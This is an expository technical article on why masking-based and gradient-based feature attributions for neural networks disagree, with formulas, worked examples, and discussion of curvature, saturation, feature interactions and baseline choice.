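# Disagreement between masking-based and gradient-based explanations, and training models to make explanations reliable

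## What masking-based and gradient-based explanations compute

A neural network computes its output from an input using millions or billions of learned weights, and reading those weights does not tell a person why a particular input led to a particular output. Feature attribution is a common approach to this question. An *attribution* is a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, that represent how much each part mattered for a single prediction.

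A sentiment classifier is a model that sorts text, such as film reviews, into positive and negative. Suppose it labels the review "Dull plot, superb acting" as "positive". An attribution assigns each word a number for how much it mattered to that output. It might give "superb" a large positive number, "dull" a negative one, and "plot" almost nothing. The words are the *features*, the units of the input that each receive a number. In an image the features are pixels or patches, in a table they are columns, and in a language model they are usually tokens, the words and word pieces that the model's software splits text into. The *prediction score* is the single number being explained, usually the model's raw output for one class (its logit) or the probability of that class, which in this example is "positive". All the methods below are *post-hoc explanations*: an analyst computes them from a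 finished model without altering its training.

When we say that a word in a review mattered, we are comparing the review with a version that lacks the word. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people assign blame the same way, by implicitly comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Most models have no input value that means "absent", so the analyst has to pick a stand-in, called the *baseline*. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. For language models, the baseline can be a special mask token.

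### Masking-based attribution

Masking-based methods run the model on altered copies of the input and compare the resulting scores. The simplest of them computes the *removal effect*, also known as leave-one-out or occlusion:

$$r_i = f(x) - f(x_{i \to b})$$

Here $f$ is the prediction score, $x$ is the full input, and $x_{i \to b}$ is the same input with feature $i$ set to its baseline. Suppose the classifier gives the full review a score of 1.4 and the review without "superb" a score of −1.6. The removal effect of "superb" is then 3.0. If the score rises to 3.4 without "dull", the removal effect of "dull" is −2.0. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this idea to sentiment models by erasing words and recording the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. For images, the usual method is to cover part of the image with a grey patch.

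LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many features at once and then works out each one's share by regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The procedure for a text runs as follows. The software draws a random number, then a random set of that many distinct words, and so splits the review into words to keep and words to delete. A string $z$ of ones and zeros records which words stayed. The model scores the shortened review $x_z$. After a few thousand repetitions, the software fits a linear function

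$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

by choosing the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl[f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\bigl(-D(x, x_z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr).$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to copies closer to the original. $D$ is a distance (for text, the cosine distance) and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attribution. Ribeiro and his co-authors also cap the number of words in the explanation, selecting them with a sparse regression before the final fit. The default software instead uses weighted ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients slightly towards zero, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024).

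The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the common standard for several attribution methods under the name SHAP. The features are the players and the prediction score is the payoff. Start with every feature at its baseline and switch the real features on one at a time, in some order. Each feature gets credit for the change in score at the moment it enters. The Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

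$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ keep their real values and the rest are set to the baseline. The fraction is the share of the $d!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. Four words have 24 orders. In the order "acting, dull, superb, plot", the credit for "dull" is the score of "dull acting" minus the score of "acting" alone. The average includes the removal effect, which is the credit a feature gets when it enters last, as it does in one of every $d$ orders. In any single order, the credits add up to the change in score from the all-baseline input to the full input, so the Shapley values also add up to $f(x) - f(b)$.

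An exact calculation needs the score of every subset of features, $2^d$ in all, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut, KernelSHAP. They proved that a regression of LIME's form returns exactly the Shapley values if it drops the penalty on large coefficients and replaces LIME's weights with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

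where $|z|$ is the number of features kept. These weights favour copies that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. In practice the software samples some of the masks and accepts an approximation. SHAP implementations also often replace absent features with values from many background examples and average the scores, where the formula above assumes one fixed baseline.

### Gradient-based attribution

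The other family starts from the slope of the prediction score. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes with respect to a network's weights during training, can equally well compute the slope with respect to each input feature:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For an image, this *gradient* measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017, *SmoothGrad*).

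Words are discrete, so a gradient can't be taken with respect to a word directly, as it can with respect to a pixel's brightness. Language models begin by replacing each token with an *embedding*, a vector of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers, and everything after that step is continuous arithmetic. The gradient for a text is therefore the slope with respect to the numbers in the embeddings. This gives a vector of slopes for each token, which the analyst has to reduce to one number. One option is the length of the vector, which is never negative and so cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Another is the dot product of the slopes with the embedding itself, which keeps the sign. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a related method that treats the one-hot code of each token (a one at the token's place in the vocabulary, zeros elsewhere)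 as if it were continuous, and takes the length of the gradient over the vocabulary.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

People who work with linear models routinely debug a prediction by looking at each coefficient times its feature's value, and Sundararajan and colleagues present the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network. Gradient times input uses a baseline of zero, and for any other baseline, $x_i - b_i$ replaces the leading $x_i$. For text, summing gradient times input over an embedding's dimensions gives the dot product of the gradient and the embedding.

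*SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad after observing that the slope for a single pixel can fluctuate strongly between two images that look identical to a person. In their trials on an image classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values gave the clearest pictures, and using more than 50 copies hardly changed them. The average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose score at each point is the mean of the original model's scores over noisy copies of that point. Sarpong and Commey derive this and add that it holds only for signed slopes, as in the formula above, and not for the variant that averages absolute values.

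*Integrated Gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, takes slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages them, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the input is all baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ it is the real review, and in between every embedding is a partial version of itself. On a computer the integral becomes a sum over evenly spaced points. Along the line, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum over features of slope times displacement, so adding up the whole journey gives

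$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(b).$$

This property, called *completeness*, can be used to check the calculation. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in scores, the approximating sum needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5 percent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Integrated Gradients equals the Aumann–Shapley cost-sharing rule from economics, a continuous counterpart of the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that a short list of axioms uniquely identifies the method. Later work produced counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). They provide four sets of axioms that do identify the method within a specified class.

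### Access, cost and use

Anyone who can send inputs to a model and see its scores can compute a masking-based explanation. Computing a gradient-based explanation requires access to the model's weights, and the model must be differentiable.

| Method | Access | Computation for one prediction with $d$ features |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | outputs only | $d + 1$ model runs |
| LIME | outputs only | typically 5,000 model runs |
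| Shapley value | outputs only | $2^d$ model runs exactly, fewer with sampling |
| Gradient, gradient times input | weights | one forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | weights | about 50 forward and backward passes |
| Integrated Gradients | weights | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |

Masking can explain a model that a company offers only through a web service, or a random forest, which has no useful gradient. But masking can take a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so it takes 10,001 runs of the model just to measure the effect of removing each one. This is why analysts usually mask patches of an image instead of single pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME, using 5,000 samples on a laptop, explained a random forest in under three seconds, but that it took around ten minutes to explain each prediction of Inception, a large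 image classifier of the time. LIME is still popular, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes this to its working with any model and running faster than exact SHAP.

People often use these explanations to debug models. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. The words with the largest weights in one explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to the posts' headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure had not revealed this problem. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly found a design fault in a chemistry network when Integrated Gradients gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours. They also used the method to look for new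 rules in a question classifier, where the phrase "total number" signalled a numerical answer. In a third use, they marked the areas of a retinal photograph that contributed to a predicted grade of diabetic eye disease, so that a specialist could compare them with visible lesions.

### The linear case

For one class of models most of these methods give the same answer. Let the prediction score be linear:

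$$f(x) = c + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

In a linear model, setting feature $i$ to its baseline lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, which is the removal effect. The slope with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so gradient times input, with the same baseline, also gives $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. Integrated Gradients gives the same result because the average of a constant slope is still $w_i$. In the Shapley calculation, switching on feature $i$ adds $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ regardless of which features are already present, so the average over all orders, the Shapley value, is the same amount.

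The scores in the film review came from such a model. Its weights are −2.0 for "dull", −0.1 for "plot", 3.0 for "superb" and 0.5 for "acting". Each input is one if the word is present and zero if it is absent. All four methods return exactly those weights, which add up to the score of 1.4.

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that the removal effect, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are equivalent for linear models with a zero baseline. Conversely, they proved that the model must behave linearly for these methods' attributions to add up, for every group of features, to the change in score when the whole group is removed.

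LIME fits the same pattern, with caveats. Its regression can fit a linear model exactly, but the sampling, the penalty and the way the model encodes its input can all change the coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, showed that for a linear function LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) showed that for text classifiers that use TF-IDF values (word counts adjusted for how common each word is), LIME's coefficient for a word is proportional to the word's weight times its TF-IDF value, up to small error terms.

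Even for a linear model, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad differ from the other methods because they return $w_i$ without the factor $x_i - b_i$. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) checked this in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* using a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from World Health Organization data. Across 100 test cases, the gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the model's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, the removal effect, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients returned the weights multiplied by the input.

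Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, for an investor who put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so it ranks the second higher, which is the right ranking for deciding where to put the next dollar. Gradient times input ranks the first higher, because it contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second contributed $10,000. The gradient measures a slope and gradient times input measures a contribution, so their rankings can disagree even on a model this simple.

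Changing the baseline can also reverse the order. Suppose the average investor puts $100,000 into the first investment and $200 into the second, and we use these averages as the baseline instead of zero. The first investment now has a contribution of zero, because this investor put in the average amount, and the second has 10 × $800 = $8,000. Lundberg and Lee give this version, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, as the SHAP value of a linear model with independent features, where $E[x_i]$ is the feature's average.

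When the removal effect, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the exact Shapley value differ on the same prediction, either their baselines differ or the model is not linear over the inputs involved. Some trained networks are close to linear. Ancona and colleagues found that all the methods they compared gave practically the same attributions on a shallow network that classifies IMDB film reviews. They concluded that each word contributed to the score almost independently of its context.

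## Why a slope and a removal can give different answers

In a linear model, the slope with respect to a feature is the same everywhere, but in most trained networks it changes with the input. A gradient measures the slope only at the actual input, whereas removing a feature moves the input far from that point. The two methods can therefore give results that differ in size, ranking and even sign.

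### Local and finite changes

Take one feature and hold all the others at their real values. Let this feature move from its baseline $b_i$ to its real value $x_i$, and write $\delta_i = x_i - b_i$ for the distance. The score changes along the way at a rate given by the slope, so adding up the slope over the whole segment gives the total change, which is the removal effect:

$$r_i = \delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x_{i \to b_i + \alpha\delta_i}\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

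The integral is the average slope in feature $i$ between the baseline and the input. The removal effect is therefore this average slope times the distance between them, while gradient times input is the slope at the input times the same distance. Ancona and colleagues give this identity for a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients also averages slopes, but along a path where all the features change together, while the removal effect changes only feature $i$.

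The gradient and the removal effect can have opposite signs even for a function of one variable. Let $f(x) = x(3 - x)$, with the input at 2 and the baseline at 0. Crop yield might depend on fertiliser in this way, rising at first and then falling once there is too much. The slope is $3 - 2x$, which drops steadily from 3 at the baseline to −1 at the input. Its average is 1, so the removal effect is $1 \times 2 = +2$, while the gradient at the input is −1. Both numbers are correct, because a farmer using 2 units of fertiliser would harvest slightly more with a little less and far less with none.

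A squared term is a simple case where a slope and a removal give different answers. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) simulated an outcome that was the sum of three ordinary features and the square of a fourth, plus noise, and trained a small network on 2,000 examples. On 1,000 test cases, the gradient and SmoothGrad gave each ordinary feature a score close to 1, whatever its value. For the squared feature, which ranged from −1 to 2, their scores were spread almost evenly, as expected from its slope, $2x$. When that feature equals −1, its slope is −2, but it adds 1 to the outcome compared with a value of zero. Koenen and Wright argue that attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and less because some produce better explanations than others.

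Ancona and colleagues class gradient times input as a "global" method, one that describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline, but its only information about the model is the slope at the input. It approximates the effect of removing a feature well when that slope is close to the average slope between the baseline and the input. In their experiments with handwritten digits, it matched the removal effect on a network with tanh activations better than the other gradient-based methods did. They took this to suggest that the two slopes were nearly equal there.

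Fine ripples in the prediction score have the opposite effect. Consider $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Its slope swings between −9 and 11 over tiny distances, yet moving $x$ from 0 to 1 always changes the score by 1, give or take 0.01. The ripple therefore strongly affects the gradient but barely changes the result of a removal. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) similarly describes masking-based methods as finite-difference estimates of a gradient, with coarse masks that filter out rapid variation.

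For text, $\delta_i$ is a vector, the difference between a word's embedding and the baseline's, so the product in the identity becomes a dot product. Everything else stays the same.

### How curvature limits the difference

*Curvature* is the rate at which the slope changes as the input moves, which for a single feature is the second derivative. Suppose its size never exceeds $B$ on the segment. At a distance $s$ from the input, the slope can then differ from the slope at the input by at most $Bs$. Averaging this over the segment gives at most $B|\delta_i|/2$, and multiplying by the distance gives

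$$\bigl|\,r_i - \delta_i\, g_i\,\bigr| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}B\,\delta_i^2,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient. This is a form of Taylor's theorem. In the fertiliser example the second derivative is −2 everywhere, so $B = 2$ and the bound is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$. The removal effect is 2 and gradient times input is −2, so the actual difference is also 4. No smaller bound could hold for all functions.

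The bound also implies that gradient times input and the removal effect have the same sign whenever the size of the gradient exceeds $B|\delta_i|/2$. Distance to the baseline matters more than curvature because it is squared in the bound, so a baseline twice as far away allows four times the difference. Replacing a whole word or blacking out a pixel is a large step by this measure.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) applies a version of this bound to removal and to gradient times input when the features are human-readable concepts instead of pixels. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes a method for language models, applies another version to the removal of a group of tokens and adds a lower bound. If the curvature has a magnitude of at least $\mu$ everywhere along the segment, the difference for one feature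 is at least $\mu\delta_i^2/2$. Without such a minimum, the difference may be small because the function may be flat in that direction or positive and negative curvature may cancel.

Curvature also limits how far other methods can differ from gradient times input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers all methods that satisfy the axioms of completeness, sensitivity and linearity. If the model is smooth enough, each of these methods equals gradient times input plus a Taylor remainder.

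Many networks are not smooth, often because their units use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which is flat for negative $z$ and has a slope of 1 for positive $z$. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear. Its slope is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundary, or *kink*, between two pieces. The second derivative is zero wherever it exists, but Taylor's theorem does not allow for the jumps, so setting $B = 0$ on this basis would lead to the false conclusion that slopes and removals always agree.

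For these networks the bound has to limit the change in slope itself. If the slope on the segment never differs from the slope at the input by more than $V$, then

$$\bigl|\,r_i - \delta_i\, g_i\,\bigr| \le V\,|\delta_i|.$$

There is also an exact formula. Suppose $\delta_i$ is positive and, on the way from the baseline to the input, the slope jumps by $J_k$ at a kink that lies a distance $a_k$ from the baseline. Then

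$$r_i - \delta_i\, g_i = -\sum_k J_k\, a_k,$$

because the slope at the input is wrong by $J_k$ over a stretch of length $a_k$. A kink just short of the input therefore causes a larger error than an equal jump near the baseline.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) suggests using softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, to gain insight into ReLU networks with Taylor expansions. Using softplus makes $B$ finite, but the first bound is still not useful. Softplus with sharpness $\beta$, $\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$, has a maximum curvature of $\beta/4$, which grows without limit as the curve approaches a ReLU. Its slope stays between 0 and 1, so $V$ remains small.

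### Saturation

A score is *saturated* when it stops changing with a feature before the feature reaches its real value. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) illustrates this with $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. The score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at the input is 0, but removing the feature lowers the score by 1. The kink formula gives the same difference of 1, because the slope changes by −1 at a distance of 1 from the baseline.

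Large image classifiers can saturate early. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tested Inception by scaling the brightness of every pixel in an image from zero up to its actual value. For most images, the score had levelled off by 20 percent of full brightness, including some whose final score was well below 1. The intermediate layers saturated too. When the score has levelled off, the gradient at the full image describes only the flat part of the score's curve.

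Integrated Gradients includes both the steep and flat parts of the path. Where the score barely changes, the pixels' contributions must add up to nearly zero, but individual contributions can still be large. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found that these flat stretches could substantially affect the final attributions. Leaving them out made the method less sensitive to noise and, by the paper's measures, more faithful to ImageNet classifiers.

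With two features, saturation can also make the removal effect zero. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for the highest possible score:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad x = (1, 1), \qquad b = (0, 0).$$

The sum is 2 at the input, above the cap of 1, so a small change in either word doesn't change the output and both gradients are 0. Deleting one word leaves the sum at 1, so both removal effects are also 0. Integrated Gradients increases both words together. The slope for each word is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so each word gets 1/2. In the Shapley calculation, whichever word enters first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each word again gets 1/2 when averaged over the two orders.

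In this case the gradient agrees with one masking-based method, and Integrated Gradients agrees with another. The gradient and the method that agrees with it consider only a change from the full input. They give "superb" and "excellent" a total of zero, even though the score is 1 with both words and 0 without them. Integrated Gradients and the method that agrees with it also consider inputs where both words are partly or wholly absent.

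*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructed an equivalent test for images, with two patches that contributed equally and could each produce the full prediction alone. One method tested, Extremal Perturbation, searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction when everything else is masked. It tended to select one of the two patches. Masking alone can therefore lead to the conclusion that neither of two redundant features matters, that both matter equally, or that only one matters.

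### Interaction between features

Two features *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Sarpong and Commey use the simplest case, the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, to show how methods can disagree without any being wrong. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, removing either feature lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each has a removal effect of 1. Each also has a slope of 1. By either measure, the two features receive a total of 2, although the score rises by only 1 from the baseline. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each feature 1/2.

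Deng and colleagues derived a general account of how methods distribute such effects. They expand the score around the baseline as a Taylor series, a sum of terms such as $c\,(x_1-b_1)^2(x_2-b_2)$. Terms with only one feature describe what that feature does independently. Terms with several features describe an interaction, and an interaction term disappears as soon as any of its features returns to its baseline. Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room:

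$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}},$$

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is not. The removal effect of the book is $3 + 2 = 5$, because both terms vanish without it. Its Shapley value is $3 + 2/3$, because the three objects share the interaction equally. By the same rules the lamp has a removal effect of 2 and a Shapley value of 2/3.

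Deng and colleagues proved that fourteen attribution methods all amount to distributing such terms among the features, and that the methods differ in the share each feature receives. Let $\kappa_i$ be the power to which feature $i$ appears in a term, and $|S|$ the number of features in that term. The table below gives the shares for the methods discussed here. Deng and colleagues treat gradient times input as a first-order approximation, but its share in the table comes from differentiating a term at the input, which brings down the exponent $\kappa_i$ as a factor.

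| Method | Share of the term given to feature $i$ | $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1), baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $\kappa_i$ | 2 and 1 |
| Removal effect | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | $\kappa_i / \sum_j \kappa_j$ | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Shapley value | $1/\lvert S\rvert$ | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Four attribution methods give four different answers for the function $x_1^2 x_2$. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both rank the first feature above the second, because the first is squared. The removal effect and the Shapley value treat the features as equal, because removing either one makes the function zero. For Integrated Gradients, both features equal $\alpha$ on the straight path, so the slopes are $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$, which average to 2/3 and 1/3 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

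The shares also explain the change of sign in the fertiliser example. At $x = 2$, the first-power term of $3x - x^2$ is 6 and the second-power term is −4. The removal effect is their sum, 2. Gradient times input includes the second-power term twice, so it equals $6 - 8 = -2$.

If no feature appears to a power higher than one, as in the study-room function, the methods in the table give only two different answers. Gradient times input equals the removal effect, and Integrated Gradients equals the Shapley value. Any disagreement between the removal effect and Integrated Gradients on such a model comes from how they divide interactions. Someone who compared only those two methods might wrongly attribute it to the difference between masking and gradients.

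Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value also agree when each feature contributes separately through any smooth curve, and on plain products, as Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, extend this to sums of products in which the same function applies to every feature in a product, such as $e^{x_1}e^{x_2}$. They describe these cases as "still quite special" because swapping the features in an interaction must leave it unchanged, which is not true of $x_1^2x_2$.

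Feng and colleagues also single out $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which arises naturally in ReLU networks. With a zero baseline and the input (2, 1), the first feature is larger all along the straight path from the baseline to the input, so Integrated Gradients assigns 2 to the first feature and 0 to the second. The Shapley value also includes the case where only the second feature is present and the output is 1, so it assigns 1.5 and 0.5. Removing the first feature lowers the output by 1, and removing the second leaves it unchanged.

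Feng and colleagues tested how much such differences matter in fitted models by training ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated examples and comparing the two methods at 100 points. In one simulation the features had separate effects, so the methods would agree exactly on the true function, but they differed slightly on the network. In another simulation, with eight features and several kinds of interaction, the methods already differed on the true function. The differences on the network were not much larger, and Feng and colleagues judged them to be "not excessively big". This suggests that the interactions caused most of the disagreement and the network's approximation added little, but a model with eight inputs is weak evidence about image classifiers or language models.

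### One removal or an average over many

The removal effect is one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages. With two features, an analyst can measure the effect of switching on the first when the second is either present or absent. On a graph whose axes are the two features' values, these measurements run along opposite sides of a rectangle that has the baseline and the input at opposite corners. The removal effect uses the side that ends at the input, the Shapley value averages the effects along both sides, and Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal from the baseline to the input.

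The difference matters most when many features work as a group. Ancona and colleagues examined a network with sigmoid activations that classified a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high attribution scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, but the removal effect did not. They then set pixels to zero one at a time, in each method's ranked order, and recorded how quickly the network's score changed. The ranking by removal effect changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking by Integrated Gradients changed it more. Their explanation is that no single pixel in the middle matters much, but removing several together lowers the score.

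Ancona and colleagues drew random groups of pixels or words and compared the sum of each group's attributions with the change in score when the whole group was removed. For groups of one, attributions calculated by removing a single pixel or word at a time correlated perfectly with the change in score, by definition. In every experiment, this correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. The size of the units removed matters for the same reason. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares, the main subject stood out only with larger squares.

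With the same model and baseline, LIME can give either kind of answer, depending on how it weights the altered copies. In the earlier example, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the copies with one or both words score 1 and the copy with neither scores 0. A linear fit that weights all four copies equally gives each word a coefficient of 1/2, the same as its Shapley value. If LIME gives less weight to the copy with neither word, because it is furthest from the original, the coefficients shrink towards 0, which is the effect of removing either word alone.

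### Masked scores do not determine slopes

If every feature is rescaled so that 0 is its baseline and 1 is its real value, each copy of the input with some features set to their baselines is a corner of a $d$-dimensional cube, where $d$ is the number of features. The unaltered input is the corner where every coordinate is 1. The removal effect, LIME and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline depend only on the model's scores at the corners. Hama and colleagues make this point about the Shapley value and contrast it with Integrated Gradients, which depends on the slopes along the cube's main diagonal. The gradient depends only on the model's behaviour in an arbitrarily small region around the input.

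The functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ both have a score of 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners, so every method that masks features fully must give the same explanation for both. At (1, 1), the slopes with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 1 for the first function, but 2 and 1 for the second. In the terms of Deng and colleagues, the corner scores determine the total interaction within each group of features, known in game theory as the Harsanyi dividend. They do not determine which powers make up that total, and the slopes depend on those powers.

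This freedom has no limit. Choose any $2^d$ numbers as the scores at the corners and any $d$ numbers as the slopes at the input, and some smooth function will match them all. To construct it, start with a sum of plain products that has the chosen scores at the corners, which always exists. Then add

$$\sum_i c_i\, x_i (x_i - 1).$$

Each added term is zero when $x_i$ is 0 or 1, so the values at the corners do not change. The term's slope at $x_i = 1$ is $c_i$, so choosing $c_i$ can produce any slope there.

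A function can also change at the corners while its slopes at the input remain the same. For example, adding $c\,(1 - x_1)^2 x_2$ to a function of two features changes the score at (0, 1) by $c$, which lowers the removal effect of the first feature by $c$. At (1, 1), the added term and both of its slopes are zero, so an analyst who has only the gradient there cannot detect the change, however large $c$ is.

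Integrated Gradients depends on more than either set of measurements, and it can also differ from the Shapley value when a feature's size matters. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at the original, unscaled input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature alone is still enough for a score of 1, so the Shapley value remains 1/2 for each. On the straight path from the baseline to the input, the score rises only until the features sum to 1. The first feature grows three times as fast as the second, so Integrated Gradients assigns them 3/4 and 1/4. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists this pattern, called *proportionality*, among the properties an attribution method may have. Proportionality means that if the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions should be proportional to the features' values.

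These constructions show what is possible for functions in general, and training might rule out the extreme cases. But language models are usually trained only on whole tokens, so the training data don't directly constrain the scores at points between a token's embedding and the baseline. Those points connect the slope to the removal effect. The data may also contain nothing like the masked corners. The position of these corners depends on the choice of baseline, which is a further cause of disagreement.

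An analyst can infer a removal effect from a slope, or the reverse, only by assuming something about how the model behaves between the corners, such as a limit on its curvature. The term $c\,x_1(x_1 - 1)$ changes the slope at the input by $c$, but it also adds $2c$ to the second derivative. If the curvature cannot exceed $B$, a feature's slope and its removal effect can differ by at most $B/2$ on the rescaled cube, which is one reason to train models for low curvature.

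## What a model does with an input that has parts missing

The removal effect compares the model's score on the real input with its score on an altered one. Developers train a model on inputs like the real one, but usually not on photographs with a grey square in the middle or sentences with a vector of zeros in place of a word. An input unlike those in the training data is *out-of-distribution*, and the model's score on it is an extrapolation from that data.

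Let $u_i$ be the score that the remaining features would justify if feature $i$ were truly absent. The removal effect then has two parts:

$$r_i = \underbrace{f(x) - u_i}_{\text{role of the feature}} \;+\; \underbrace{u_i - f(x_{i \to b})}_{\text{reaction to the replacement}}$$

The analyst sees only the sum of the effect of losing the word and the model's reaction to the mask itself. In the film review, the removal effects of "superb" and "plot" were 3.0 and −0.1. Suppose that the classifier also lowers its score by 0.5 whenever a mask token appears, whatever the token hides. The removal effects become 3.5 and 0.4, so "plot" appears to support the positive verdict. A constant reaction like this one doesn't change the ranking of the words, but one that varies with the position or shape of the mask can.

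### Common baselines and their assumptions

Every baseline is a guess at a replacement the model would not react to. Different baselines rest on different assumptions, and each fails in some cases.

| Baseline | Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (black pixel, zero vector) | Zero is not evidence for anything | Black is evidence of night in a street scene |
| Grey patch | A flat mid-tone is neutral | The patch adds four straight edges |
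| Data mean | The average value is typical | A yes/no column may average 0.4, which no record contains |
| Blur | The prediction depends on fine detail | Large shapes and colours survive |
| Random token | An unrelated word adds nothing on average | Any single word has a meaning and may break the grammar |
| Deletion | Only the deleted word changes | Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves praise |
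| Mask token | The model learned that the token stands for missing content | Many language models never met such a token in training |
| Sample from the data | Another example shows what could have been there | The sample may clash with its new surroundings |

Another problem with a fixed baseline is that a feature whose real value equals the baseline gets a score of zero, even if the model relies on it. With a black baseline, the removal effect, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all give a score of zero to the black fur of a black cat.

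Specialists don't agree on how best to erase information from an image, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). It suggests blurring or in-painting, which fills the gap with generated content. But blurring may erase too little. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blurred entire photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and could still roughly tell what most of them showed.

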